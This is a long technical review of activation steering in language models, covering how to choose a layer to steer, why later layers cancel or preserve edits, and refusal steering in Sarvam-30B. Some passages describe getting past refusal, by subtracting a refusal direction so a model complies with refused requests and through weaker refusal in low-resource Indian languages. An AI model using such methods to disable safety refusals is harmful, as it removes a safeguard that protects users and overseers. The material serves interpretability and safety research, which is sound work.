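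## Predicting the right layer from cheap measurements

Suppose an engineer wants Qwen2.5-Omni to refuse harmful requests in 14 categories. The language model has 28 layers, and the engineer tries five steering strengths and three choices of token position: the last prompt token, all prompt tokens, or every generated token. A full search takes 28 × 5 × 3 × 14 = 5,880 runs. With 32 test prompts per run, someone has to judge 188,160 answers, not counting random controls.

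The best layer to steer in one model may not be the best in another. According to *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), the best layer for steering refusal was layer 20 in a Qwen model, layer 10 in a Llama model and layer 8 in a Mistral model. Steering every layer avoids the choice but can make the model less accurate. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) reports that editing neurons in 21 selected layers raised a model's accuracy from 31.56% to 32.92%, while editing all 36 layers lowered it to 29.41%.

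Another option is to search only the layers that usually work. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, tests every second layer between 25% and 80% of the model's depth, which is about eight layers in a 28-layer model. This range excludes the last layer, which was best or tied for best in both reasoning models that Li and colleagues steered. Several research groups have therefore looked for a measurement that could identify good layers before any steering.

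### An early warning from fact editing

An influential negative result comes from work on editing facts, which changes a model's weights permanently. Researchers had been choosing where to edit with causal tracing, which patches the clean state at one layer ℓ into a run where noise corrupts the name of the subject, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in". The tracing effect is

p(correct answer | noised subject, clean state at ℓ) − p(correct answer | noised subject)

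*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared this tracing effect with the success of edits to 652 facts in GPT-J. For ROME, a method that rewrites one MLP weight matrix, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Across five editing problems and four editing methods, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance.

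The wider comparison is stronger evidence than the ROME figure. ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably lies between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to explain. In the wider comparison, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added almost nothing.

Layer prediction could still work for steering despite this result. ROME computes a new edit for each fact and layer, and Hase and colleagues suggest that such an edit can override information gathered in other layers. A difference-of-means steering vector is not optimised to produce a particular answer, so its effect may depend much more on the layer. But the result shows that a plausible account of where a model stores something needs testing against actual edits before anyone uses it to choose a site.

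### Reading intermediate states through the output vocabulary

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes the Linear Accessibility Profile, whose main component uses the logit lens. At each layer, it is the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct next token first:

A(ℓ) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ argmaxᵥ (W · Norm(hₗ⁽ⁱ⁾))ᵥ = tᵢ ]

W is the unembedding matrix, hₗ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the state for prompt i at layer ℓ, and tᵢ is the correct token. If the lens gives the right answer on 54 of 100 prompts at some layer, A is 0.54 there. Calculating A takes one unsteered pass per prompt. Billa advises steering at the layer with the highest A, and expecting negligible effects from a difference of means if A stays below 0.05 at every layer.

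To test the choice of layer, Billa used five families of prompts with one-token answers, such as arithmetic and days of the week. The steering vector was the mean activation on prompts with a particular answer, such as "November", minus the mean on the rest. Billa measured how much steering raised that token's probability, and reports rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.92 between A and this rise across layers. The table shows the rise in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model, at the layers that different rules select.

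| Prompts | Best layer from full search | Highest A | Always second-to-last layer | Most accurate trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | not run |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | not run |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The rule based on A did very well, but always steering at the second-to-last layer, which requires no measurement, did almost as well. Both A and the steering effect increase with depth, and controlling for depth reduces their correlation, pooled over the five families, from 0.78 to 0.51. The table also excludes the final layer, where the lens behaves oddly. If Billa had included it, the rule would have chosen that layer for geography, and steering there had about 0.1% of the effect of steering at layer 22.

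The trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, so its accuracy was of little use for distinguishing good layers from bad ones. A trained correction to the logit lens, which reveals concepts at earlier layers, also made the choice of layer worse for every family except geography. Billa attributes this to the uncorrected lens using the same unembedding that is later applied to the steering vector. That shared unembedding makes the uncorrected lens's success less surprising because, as the formula in *MetaSteer* implies, a late edit that the unembedding maps onto "November" will make "November" more likely. This helps with choosing a layer for one-token answers, but it is little help in finding which layers determine whether a model refuses.

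A separate test measured which concepts can be steered at all, using 24 families with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia, in five models. The highest A for each family correlated with its largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91. Some of that agreement comes from families where both numbers were close to zero. Among families with A above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, though it stayed above 0.8 in the other three. The prediction was also clearly wrong for some families. In Gemma, for example, A reached 0.27 for "even or odd", but steering raised the target's probability by less than 0.01 because the vector did not point towards the token "odd".

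"Dangerous or safe" scored zero on A, and steering with it did not work. A model may fail to complete a sentence with the word "dangerous" and still refuse dangerous requests, so an engineer should not abandon refusal steering because of such a score.

Billa steered refusal in a small 16-layer Llama model. Subtracting the refusal direction at layer 13 made the model comply with requests it had refused, but subtracting it at layer 0 changed nothing. Instead of A, Billa measured how well the direction separated harmful from harmless prompts. Across the eight layers steered, this separation had a correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect, which is evidence for measuring separation.

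### Separation along the steering direction

The discriminability index d′ measures separation directly. It uses the two groups of states from which the steering vector was built, projected onto the line through their means:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each group's projections. The statistic resembles the d′ in the earthquake study, but it describes internal states instead of decisions. In the opening two-dimensional example, the harmful and benign means were 3.6 and −1.4, which are 5 apart. If both groups have a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 2.5. If both standard deviations are 5, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily.

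*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) used the index to explain why some behaviours are hard to steer. In the nine least steerable datasets, the two groups overlapped along the steering line. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) examined 36 datasets of two-option questions and likewise found that steering was more reliable when the groups were better separated. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) reports that simple separation measures still correlate strongly with steerability after controlling for layer and dataset.

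Hundia and colleagues chose layers using d′, a measure of separation. Computing it takes no extra model runs because it uses only the states already recorded for the steering vector. Trying the top-ranked layer takes five steered runs per behaviour and trying the top three takes 15, instead of 110 for a full search. They applied the method to multiple-choice tests and to open-ended answers, and for the latter they built the vector in three ways. The table gives the median share of the best layer's improvement that each shortcut achieved.

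| Task and source of the vector | Highest d′ | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Open-ended, average over response | 89% | 100% |
| Open-ended, last prompt token | 80% | 99% |
| Open-ended, last response token | 33% | 90% |

Some misses were large, which the medians don't show. When Llama was steered towards hallucination with the vector from the last prompt token, the top three layers reached a score of 0.60, while the best layer reached 0.97. The last response token was a poor basis for choosing a single layer, and its vectors also steered less well overall.

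Their experiment changed the vector and the measurement together, so it can't show which states best predict the layer to steer. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) separates the two. Vectors averaged over whole responses steered better, but states at the end of the prompt indicated more clearly which layers to steer.

Hundia and colleagues compare their chosen layers only with the full search, not with three random layers. A random comparison matters because neighbouring layers may be largely interchangeable. In *TopoSteer* (2026), which introduces another layer-selection method, steering two random layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored within three points of steering the method's chosen layers on every task. Some of the 97% in the table might therefore be achievable without using d′.

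*Selective Steering* (2026) uses a simpler criterion, steering only layers where the two groups' mean projections have opposite signs. The result depends on where zero lies. Adding 2 to both means in the example gives 5.6 and 0.6, so the layer fails the test even though the groups are as far apart as before. Unless the states are centred first, d′ is the safer measure.

### Readable enough, with enough layers left

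Wang and colleagues, whose emotion study found that the best layers for probing and steering differ, proposed a rule with two factors. A layer should steer well if a probe can read the concept there and enough layers remain to act on the edit:

effect(L) ∝ max(0, p(L) − θ) × max(0, L_max − L − τ)

p(L) is the probe's accuracy at layer L, L_max is the last layer, and θ and τ are thresholds. Suppose the last layer is 27, θ is 0.40 and τ is 0. Probe accuracies of 0.50 at layer 10, 0.60 at layer 18 and 0.62 at layer 26 give products of 1.7, 1.8 and 0.22. The rule then favours layer 18, although the probe does best at layer 26.

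| Model | θ | τ | Layer from the rule | Best layer in the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.54 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.24 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 10 | 19 |

The two close matches are weak evidence for the rule, because Wang and colleagues searched for θ and τ separately in each model, apparently using the same steering sweep that the rule is meant to replace. It is easy to match one layer by adjusting two numbers. The fitted τ also varies from 0 to 14 between models, so there is no obvious value to use for a new model.

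The form of the rule explains its nine-layer miss on MiniCPM, though the measured peak there is doubtful. MiniCPM's probe did best at layer 10. After that layer, the first factor can't exceed its layer-10 value and the second can only shrink, so no choice of thresholds could have moved the predicted peak to layer 19. The rule can't account for steering that works best after the probe's peak, only before it.

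The rule also predicts that steering at the last layer has no effect, since no layers remain, which conflicts with the results of Li and colleagues. The rule conflicts with Billa's advice as well. In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering worked best a few layers before the emotion word became prominent in the logit lens, so an engineer who waited for the word would steer too late. But Billa measured the probability of the next token, while Wang and colleagues measured the emotional tone of a passage of up to 80 tokens. Raising one word's score at the end of the network is a good way to change the next token's probability but may do little to change the tone of a passage.

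### Scores for attention heads and detectors

Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, rank individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module, as well as whole layers. For each head, they train a small network that compresses the head's activation into a short sequence of codes. They then train one model on the code sequences from wanted responses and another on those from unwanted responses. If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that these models assign to an example x, its score is

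r(x) = log p₊(x) − log p₋(x)

A head's score is the probability that a random wanted response has a higher r than a random unwanted one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The method steers the highest-scoring heads and pushes harder on those with higher scores.

On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, steering 48 heads raised the multiple-choice accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 40.2% to 44.4%. The paper's headline improvement of 81.5% is relative to ITI, an older method that picks heads with linear probes. ITI lowered the model's accuracy to 24.5%.

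The choice of heads mattered more at the higher of two steering strengths. In Llama2-7B-Chat, with the same push at every head, steering at a strength of 10 scored 35.2% with the heads chosen by linear probes and 35.3% with those chosen by REAL. At a strength of 20, the linear probes' heads scored 26.1% and REAL's scored 38.1%, so REAL evidently found heads that tolerate stronger steering.

Steering can still work at layers with low scores. Zhan and colleagues also steered the same model at its five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked layers. Subtracting the vector for survival instinct reduced the probability of the matching answers from 0.534 to 0.322 at the top layers and to 0.355 at the bottom ones. Adding it raised the probability to 0.618 at the top layers but lowered it to 0.490 at the bottom ones. REAL also isn't especially fast. At 50 seconds per head, training on all 1,024 heads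 of this model one after another would take about 14 hours, although parallel training shortens this.

AutoSteer, from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models*, chooses a layer for a different purpose. The researchers take pairs of toxic and safe sentences with similar wording and compute the difference between the two states at each layer. The layer's safety awareness score is the average cosine similarity between these differences:

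S(ℓ) = average of cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) over sampled pairs i ≠ j

Here dᵢ is the difference for sentence pair i. S is 1 if toxicity shifts every pair in the same direction, and about 0 if the shifts have no direction in common. Braun found that similar agreement among training differences predicts which behaviours can be steered reliably, so S might help in choosing a steering layer. Wu and colleagues used S to choose where to detect toxicity, not where to steer. They placed a detector at the layer with the highest S, and when it detects toxicity, the system changes the output embeddings at the end of the model.

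In LLaVA-OV, a vision-language model, the score ranked layer 20 highest, and that layer was also the best of the tested layers for detection. The system reduced the share of successful attacks on one benchmark from 60.0% to 4.2%. In Chameleon, another vision-language model, the score also ranked one layer highest, but no tested layer could reliably detect toxicity that was present only in the image. On those inputs, the system reduced successful attacks only from 52.0% to 43.7%. Applying the same edit to every input reduced them to 29.3%, because the edit then also reached attacks that the detector had missed.

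### Predicting individual answers

A good layer on average may still fail on a particular request. Hundia and colleagues tested whether d′'s projection line could identify those failures. They steered the model, recorded its answer, and ran the model again on that answer without steering. They then located the resulting state a on the line:

κ = 2(a − μ)·v / ‖v‖²

μ is the midpoint between the group means and v is the unscaled difference between them. The means therefore sit at −1 and +1, and a positive κ should indicate that the answer shows the behaviour. The email request from the start, with a component of 2 along the line, has κ = 2 × (2 − 1.1) / 5 = 0.36.

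In multiple-choice tests, the sign of κ agreed almost perfectly with the answers for short-sighted choices, corrigibility and hallucination (correlation 0.92 to 1.00, where 0 is chance), but weakly or not at all for survival instinct and sycophancy (−0.07 to 0.30). The maximum d′ was roughly 5 to 10 for the first three behaviours and 1.7 to 2.5 for the other two. In open-ended generation, agreement varied widely between behaviours, models and ways of building the vector, so κ was not a reliable check there. Even where it worked, κ checks an answer the model has already given and does not predict whether steering will work.

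*When Is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) comes closer to a forecast, with a classifier that predicts from the first steps of a steered response whether the steering will succeed. On concepts absent from its training data, the classifier achieved a macro-F1 of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect. This required 1.4 million labelled responses. The classifier can save much of the work of choosing a steering strength, but it makes too many errors to serve as a safety check on individual answers.

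### Using predictions to shorten a search

These methods can succeed where a trained probe misleads because they are closer to the planned edit. The index d′ measures separation along the steering vector itself, and A uses the matrix that produces the output. Many of the tests were also easier than steering refusal, because the model only had to produce one known token or letter, often immediately after the edit. There was no long answer in which the effect could fade or the text could break down.

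The best-supported use of these measurements is to decide which layers to test first. In the search for Qwen2.5-Omni, testing three layers per behaviour instead of 28 would reduce the 5,880 runs to 630. Adding a few random layers would show whether the ranking helped. A small pilot can also guide the choice of layer. *Learning to Steer* (2025) selected layer 15 of a multimodal model by steering 200 training examples at each candidate layer and counting answers that contained words such as "dangerous".

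A high score is not evidence that the model's decision is computed at that layer, and a layer with a low score may still be a suitable place to steer. The evidence on refusal is especially limited, because only Billa's demonstration on one small model compares a layer measurement with the effect of steering refusal. None of these studies used its score to choose between an encoder, an adapter and a language model. The measure A cannot be calculated in a separate audio encoder, because the language model's unembedding does not apply to the encoder's states.

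## What later layers do to an edit

Scores such as d′ and A describe a layer before it is edited, but the effect of steering also depends on the layers that run afterwards. An edit after layer 5 of a 32-layer model passes through 27 more layers, which could turn a small push into a different answer or cancel it. An edit after layer 31 reaches the output almost intact, but it may change only the wording.

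For a small edit δ, the next layer's response is roughly Jδ. J is the layer's Jacobian, a matrix recording how much each number the layer adds changes with each number it reads. Since the layer adds its response to the residual stream, the edit becomes

δ + Jδ

If the layer rescales this direction, so that Jδ = λδ, the result is (1 + λ)δ. The layer erases the edit when λ is −1, leaves it unchanged when λ is 0, and makes it 50% larger when λ is 0.5. Ten consecutive layers with λ = −0.2 leave about 11% of the original edit.

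Negative values are common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. For the largest components of a layer's contribution, λ at the next layer clustered near −1 and near 0.5, so the next layer nearly cancels some directions and amplifies others. The paper did not measure λ for steering vectors.

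### Edits that fade and edits that come too early

*Stories in Space* followed an edit through Llama-3.1-8B as the model rated a story's happiness from 0 to 10. The edit added the weights of a happiness probe. After an edit at layer 8 alone, probes at the next few layers showed the change, but probes at later layers did not, and the rating stayed the same. With edits at layers 7 to 14, the change lasted to the output.

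The paper attributes the fading to self-repair. But a difference-of-means vector worked at a single layer, which is hard to explain if later layers generally correct single-layer edits. The probe's weights may instead point in a direction that later layers barely use, as Sadeghi and Becker's results would suggest. The vector could then still be in the residual stream at layer 20, even though a probe trained on that layer's states would not detect it. Measuring the component along the original vector at each later layer would show whether it had disappeared.

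Other edits last through later layers. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), an edit at layer 16 still had an orderly effect at layers 20 to 31, and roughly the same steering strength brought the states closest to the target at every layer measured.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) saw edited information disappear and the original information return. They gave six language models sequences of 20,000 letters from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a letter at each step. Predicting the next letter well requires a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. For example, if two states are equally likely, and the first emits F 90% of the time and the second 30%, then an F raises the probability of the first state to 0.45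 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, ignoring any move between states.

The researchers fitted a linear map from beliefs to internal states and used it to replace the current belief with another. They then read the next-letter probabilities from the edited states, using probes they had trained at every layer before making any edits. For most of the processes, edits made after roughly the first third of the network lasted, and the probes recovered the probabilities that the new belief implied. After earlier edits, the probabilities reverted to the original ones. The two Gemma models did not follow this pattern.

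Balcells and colleagues call this apparent self-repair, but the original letters were still in the prompt. A layer that computes beliefs from those letters will write the original belief regardless of any earlier edit. Layer 1 of the toy network likewise sets *a* to 1 on a harmful request, whatever its earlier value. This happens even if nothing detects the edit, because the edit comes before the computation it was meant to change.

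The models' predictions changed most when the edit was made in the final third of the layers. Inserting a random belief did not move the predictions towards the target, so the effect did not come merely from disturbing the model. But a belief state determines the next-letter probabilities, so these late edits may have worked mainly by changing those probabilities. It is not yet known whether the rest of an edited belief affects later letters.

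### Changing the computation or pushing an output

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, built a task where the difference is easy to see. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They changed the bit's internal value at layer 12 but left the written token unchanged.

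Suppose the edit changes a 1 to a 0. A model that computes from the edited value will then write 1 if the next move flips the bit and 0 if it doesn't. An edit that only pushed the model towards the token for 0 would produce 0 in both cases.

The model applied the next move to the edited value in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. Under the second set of rules, when the model wrote its own sequence of states, it followed the edited value about 86% of the time at each of the next three steps. An edit made less than halfway through a network can therefore last, provided it changes a value that later computation uses.

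On the first set of rules, the researchers also tried a function vector, a steering vector built from the average outputs of selected attention heads. It produced the intended next state in 64% of cases, a success rate fairly similar to that of the successful bit edit, but only 6–13% of its squared length lay in the dimensions that the bit edit had changed.

For ordinary word tasks, such as English-to-Spanish translation, there is no known bit to edit. Shih and colleagues instead gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B ten examples with the answers shuffled, and added a function vector to restore the intended task. They then subtracted the same vector at a later layer. If the layers in between add g(h) to an unedited state h, the state after adding and subtracting v is

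(h + v) + g(h + v) − v = h + g(h + v)

The original vector is gone, but any changes it caused in the intervening layers' output remain. If the behavioural effect survives, those layers have already converted the vector into changes that persist without it; otherwise, the later layers still depended on the vector itself.

The researchers tested 14 vectors, seven in each model. Early subtraction removed the task-specific effect in every case. Much of the effect survived only when they waited to subtract until blocks 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen, or 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. By then, matched comparison directions could also affect the answer, so the effect's survival is weak evidence of a lasting representation of the task.

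The test can overcorrect. If the intervening layers have already cancelled half of v, subtracting all of v leaves −v/2, which pushes against the task and could hide a lasting effect. Subtracting only the part of v that remains would avoid this.

The model depends on the vector until late in the network, but the vector does not seem to push an output word directly. In a supplementary run, adding the vector after the final block had almost no effect, which suggests that later blocks must process it. Shih and colleagues leave this run out of their main evidence because a related numerical check failed, with errors about ten times the limit they had set.

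A second test asked whether steering follows the meaning of an answer or its literal label. The researchers assigned the correct answer to label 0 in one version of a prompt and to label 1 in the other. If g₀ and g₁ are the changes that steering causes in the score of label 0 minus that of label 1, then

S = (g₀ − g₁) / 2

T = (g₀ + g₁) / 2

An edit that always favours the correct answer might give g₀ = 1 and g₁ = −1, so S = 1 and T = 0. An edit that always favours label 0 might give g₀ = g₁ = 1, so S = 0 and T = 1.

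| Model | S, follows the meaning | T, follows the literal label |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.315 | −1.094 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.250 | 0.225 |

Steering pushed both models slightly away from the correct meaning, and part of its effect stayed with the same label when that label's meaning changed. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels 93.3% of the time, so the labels did not confuse it. This is evidence against a general "correct answer" signal. It is weaker evidence about whether the vector represents a particular task, because there is no obvious reason to expect a vector for producing Spanish words to favour the right arbitrary label.

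The same idea would make a useful test of refusal steering. An engineer could ask a model to answer A if it would refuse a request and B if it would comply, and then swap the letters. If the steering vector makes the model more likely to answer A both times, it is only promoting that letter. If it promotes A at first and B after the swap, it is acting on something closer to the decision.

### Recovery while the steering is still on

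A model can also recover through the text it writes, even if the edit survives every layer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five Llama and Gemma models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability. They steered the models towards an unrelated topic at every generated token, using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits internal states into many narrower features. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began its explanation of probability with standing, sitting and lying positions, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again. A judging model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

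With steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses. The final attempt was better in about half of these, a successful recovery rate of 3.8%. The four smaller models were all below 1%. None of the models restarted in 7,892 responses without steering. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so the figures leave out any silent recoveries.

Reading its own off-topic text is evidently enough to make the model restart, even if it doesn't detect the vector. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy the same kind of off-topic opening, it restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% in a matched steered run. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered ones. Continued steering therefore makes recovery harder.

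It is less clear what happens after a restart. With steering still on, the text the model wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5 for relevance. Its text scored 30.4 when it continued from an equally long on-topic passage and 8.7 without one, so on-topic context accounts for about half of the improvement. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, but switching off matched random features did not, so these 26 features seem to contribute to recovery.

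The choice of layer may have inflated the rates. McKenzie and colleagues steered the 70-billion-parameter model at layer 33, even though its autoencoder came from layer 50, because steering there gave clearer recoveries. They acknowledge that choosing a layer after seeing favourable results could introduce bias. For Gemma-2-27B, they tested layers 22 and 34 and kept layer 22, which had more recoveries. The 3.8% was therefore measured at a favourable layer and may not be typical.

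They suggest that earlier edits leave more computation to correct the disturbance. The Gemma comparison is consistent with this but involves only two layers. They did not test steering towards refusal, so it is unknown how often a model steered into refusing would return to answering. Instructing the model to get back on track when it goes off topic raised the recovery rate to 14.8%, so wording elsewhere in the prompt might affect how long a safety edit works.

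### Errors that the last layers normally reverse

Later layers can overturn a preference even in an unedited model. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, used pairs of prompts in which a small difference, such as a negation, reverses the correct answer. The logit lens showed that the middle layers often favoured the wrong answer before the final layers favoured the right one. Deng defines the "dip" as the largest swing toward the wrong answer between 25% and 90% of the network's depth.

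To test whether the last layers rescue these answers, Deng scaled down what the final 15% of blocks add to the residual stream, in some runs to zero. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this lowered accuracy on one set of prompts only from 0.98 to 0.95. But in the third of prompts with the largest dips, 11.0% of answers changed, while none changed in the third with the smallest. On prompts about who did what to whom, 29.3% and 3.4% of answers changed, respectively. A Llama model showed a smaller difference, 6.7% versus none.

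Part of this result is guaranteed. When the last 15% of blocks add nothing, the output is the same as the logit lens reading at 85% of the depth, so any answer still wrong at that point must change. Answers with large dips are more likely to be among them. The experiment confirms that the last blocks reverse those preferences, but the model could ordinarily arrive at its answer this way, without a separate mechanism for catching errors.

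A late edit can look safe on average but fail on particular prompts. If some refusals form only in the last few layers, an edit there could break them while barely changing the overall refusal rate. An engineer could check for this by reporting results separately for prompts where readings from intermediate layers favour compliance.

### Why an edit might disappear

**Correction.** The usual picture of self-repair is a backup that switches on when something goes wrong. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* offers evidence that the opposition was there all along. The experiments used true-or-false questions in four models and varied the signal in one or two neurons that accounted for about half of the models' preference for the right answer. At a dose λ of 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is gone, and at −1 it has the value from the opposite statement. (This λ is separate from the rescaling factor above.)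 The contribution of a later component to the right answer is then roughly a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

With made-up values of own = 1 and γ = −3, the component normally contributes −2, so it works against the right answer. Removing the signal raises its contribution to 1. An experimenter who tried only that ablation would think a backup had switched on, when in fact the component always opposes the signal with the same strength and the ablation had removed the signal.

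Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at doses in between reasonably well. The response levelled off past full reversal. Patrawala and colleagues similarly found that the next layer's opposition grew almost linearly as they increased a layer's contribution, then began to weaken once that contribution exceeded twice its normal size. They suggest this may be why effective steering often needs very large vectors. Neither set of experiments covers long answers or refusals.

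**Redundancy.** Later layers may recompute the original value from tokens the edit did not touch, as in the belief experiment. Shih and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the state at the last prompt token with the state from a correctly ordered prompt. Replacing it at every remaining block always produced the right answer, as expected, since those blocks include the final one. Replacing it only at block 7 in Qwen or block 8 in Llama had almost no effect. The later blocks could still read the original input, as in the tic-tac-toe swaps.

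**Normalisation.** Each layer rescales the stream before using it. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to a state of length 10 gives a state of length 14.1, so rescaling shrinks the original state's contribution to 71% of its former size. As later layers add more to the stream, a fixed edit becomes a smaller share of the total, so it can fade without anything cancelling it. In the true-or-false experiments, however, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the researchers checked.

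**Unnatural states.** The vectors in the word tasks were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At full size, they had 54% of the effect of patching every remaining block in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but under 2% when scaled down to the natural size. In Qwen, three other constructed directions of the same length worked at least as well as the intended vector. *MoRFI* (2026) also found that the best steering strengths went well beyond the activation levels they were meant to restore, and suggests that later layers may turn quite different states into similar outputs. A very large edit may therefore work without resembling anything the model normally does.

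These explanations make different predictions, so an experimenter can test them by adding a few controls to the same edit:

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A backup switches on | Increase the edit in small steps | Later components respond only past some threshold |
| Constant opposition | Increase the edit in small steps | The response is proportional from the start |
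| Redundancy | Edit the tokens that supply the original value too | The original value no longer returns |
| Normalisation | Keep the rescaling factors from the unedited run | The edit stops fading |
| Unnatural states | Compare edits inside and outside the natural range | The response changes form outside it |

The graded edit is the most useful first test because it distinguishes a backup from constant opposition, which a single ablation cannot. More than one explanation may apply to the same edit, so evidence for one does not rule out the others.

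### Steering one layer or several

Steering several layers can compensate for fading, but it can also multiply the edit. Suppose an engineer adds v at eight consecutive layers, and between additions the network cancels a fraction c of what has built up. After the eighth addition, the total is

v × [1 − (1 − c)⁸] / c

If c is 0.5, the total is about 2v, while a single edit at the first layer would shrink to less than 1% of v. If the edits don't fade, the total is 8v, which may be enough to ruin the text. Steering layers 7 to 14 in *Stories in Space* could therefore have worked because it kept renewing the edit or because it made the edit much larger.

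*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports that Linear-AcT worked better in a small Gemma model when applied to every layer than to layer 20 alone. Linear-AcT moves each state a set fraction of the way towards a target, so its effect may build up less than that of adding the same vector repeatedly. Ablation has a similar advantage, because ablating the same direction a second time removes only what the layers in between have written back. It therefore suits a signal that later layers rebuild.

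Prompts also act over many layers. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measured how much a prompt describing a personality trait changed the internal states at each layer. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier researchers chose for single-layer steering was either the last layer where the prompt added a large change or the layer right after it. The total change also began to level off around that depth. A single edit there may work well because it supplies most of the accumulated change at once and leaves several layers to use it.

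When a model is edited at several layers, the later vectors may no longer suit the states they act on. For example, an edit at layer 7 changes the state that reaches layer 14, but engineers usually compute both vectors from the unsteered model. *TopoSteer* therefore also tests a sequential version, which adds one edit, runs the steered model again, and recomputes the vectors and layer scores before choosing the next layer. This takes an extra pass over the data for each additional layer.

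Editing several layers is worth trying when measurements show that a single edit fades before the output. If the edit survives and the answer still does not change, repeating it mostly adds risk, and a different direction or a later site is a better next step. To test whether spreading the edit helps, an engineer can compare edits of strength α at eight layers with a single edit of strength 8α at one layer. Running both setups with random vectors shows how much of the effect comes from disruption alone.

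## Decisions made during generation

A language model runs again for every token it writes, with its earlier tokens as input, so choosing where to intervene also means choosing when to do it. An engineer can edit layer 10 while the model reads the prompt, during the run that produces the first token, or on every run while it writes several hundred tokens of reasoning. These are different interventions even if the vector and strength are the same. An edit made in one run can affect later runs through the token it changes or through attention to the edited position.

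An edit that has a tiny effect each time it is applied can still decide the outcome if it is applied often enough. Suppose a model writes 50 sentences of reasoning, and each has a 1% chance of committing the model to refusing. The model then refuses 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5% of the time. A steering vector that increases the chance to 3% for one sentence raises the refusal rate to only 40.7%, but applying the same vector to every sentence raises it to 78.2%. Real sentences aren't independent, but an edit's failure at one step is clearly weak evidence that it would fail if applied at every step.

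The usable strength also depends on which tokens are steered. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the largest steering factor for a Llama model was 80 at the last prompt token, 80 at all output tokens, 5 at all prompt tokens, and 3 at all prompt and output tokens. As with layers, comparing these options at a single strength would put some of them at a disadvantage.

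### Refusal in Sarvam-30B

Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model for English and the main Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Models like it often refuse a harmful request in English but answer the same request in a language with less training data. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) looked for the cause using 100 pairs of malicious and benign prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

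Failure to detect harm does not seem to be the cause. At layer 11 (the layers run from 0 to 18), the difference-of-means direction for harm is nearly the same in every language, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. The middle layers also hold the least information about the prompt's language. A probe identifies the language with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18. English does have an advantage, since its harm vector is about 1.5 times as long as the others.

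Kompella and Mahajan then computed a second direction at the point where the model outputs its verdict, subtracting the mean state for answered requests from the mean state for refused ones. This refusal direction is almost perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, and its length grows from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. They conclude that the model detects harm in the middle layers and encodes refusal in late layers, in a different direction.

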